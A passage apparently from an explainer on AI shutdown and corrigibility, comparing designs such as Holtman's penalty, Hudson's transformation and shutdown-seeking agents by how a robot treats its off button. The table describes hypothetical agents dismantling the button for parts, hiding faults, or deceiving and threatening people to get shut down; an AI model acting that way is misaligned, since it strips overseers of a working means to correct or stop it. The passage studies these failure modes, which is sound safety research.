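| Holtman's penalty | Obeys it, but doesn't mend the cable | Keeps what it needs for a minimally good shutdown | Learns about shutdown only as far as the minimum requires | Has no reason to report a fault in the button |
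| Hudson's transformation | Accepts requests, but may dismantle the button for parts | Protects what its original goal requires | Plans as if requests will have no effect | Has no reason to hide things to avoid a request, and none to report them |
| Shutdown-seeking | Mends it, then tries to get someone to use it | Protects whatever helps it shut down | Wants to know how to get shut down | May deceive or threaten people to get shut down |

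Only the uncertain robot has a reason to look after the button, prepare for its use and keep the manager informed, and it loses that reason if it becomes confident in the wrong goal. Holtman suggests adding his design to agents that learn their goals from people, as an emergency stop in case the learning goes wrong. But a correction term could also cancel the 8 that Rob gains from Alice's refusals, which would remove Rob's reason to mend the cable. The signed messages avoid this problem because the robot stops when the link breaks, whether or not it has a reason to maintain the link.
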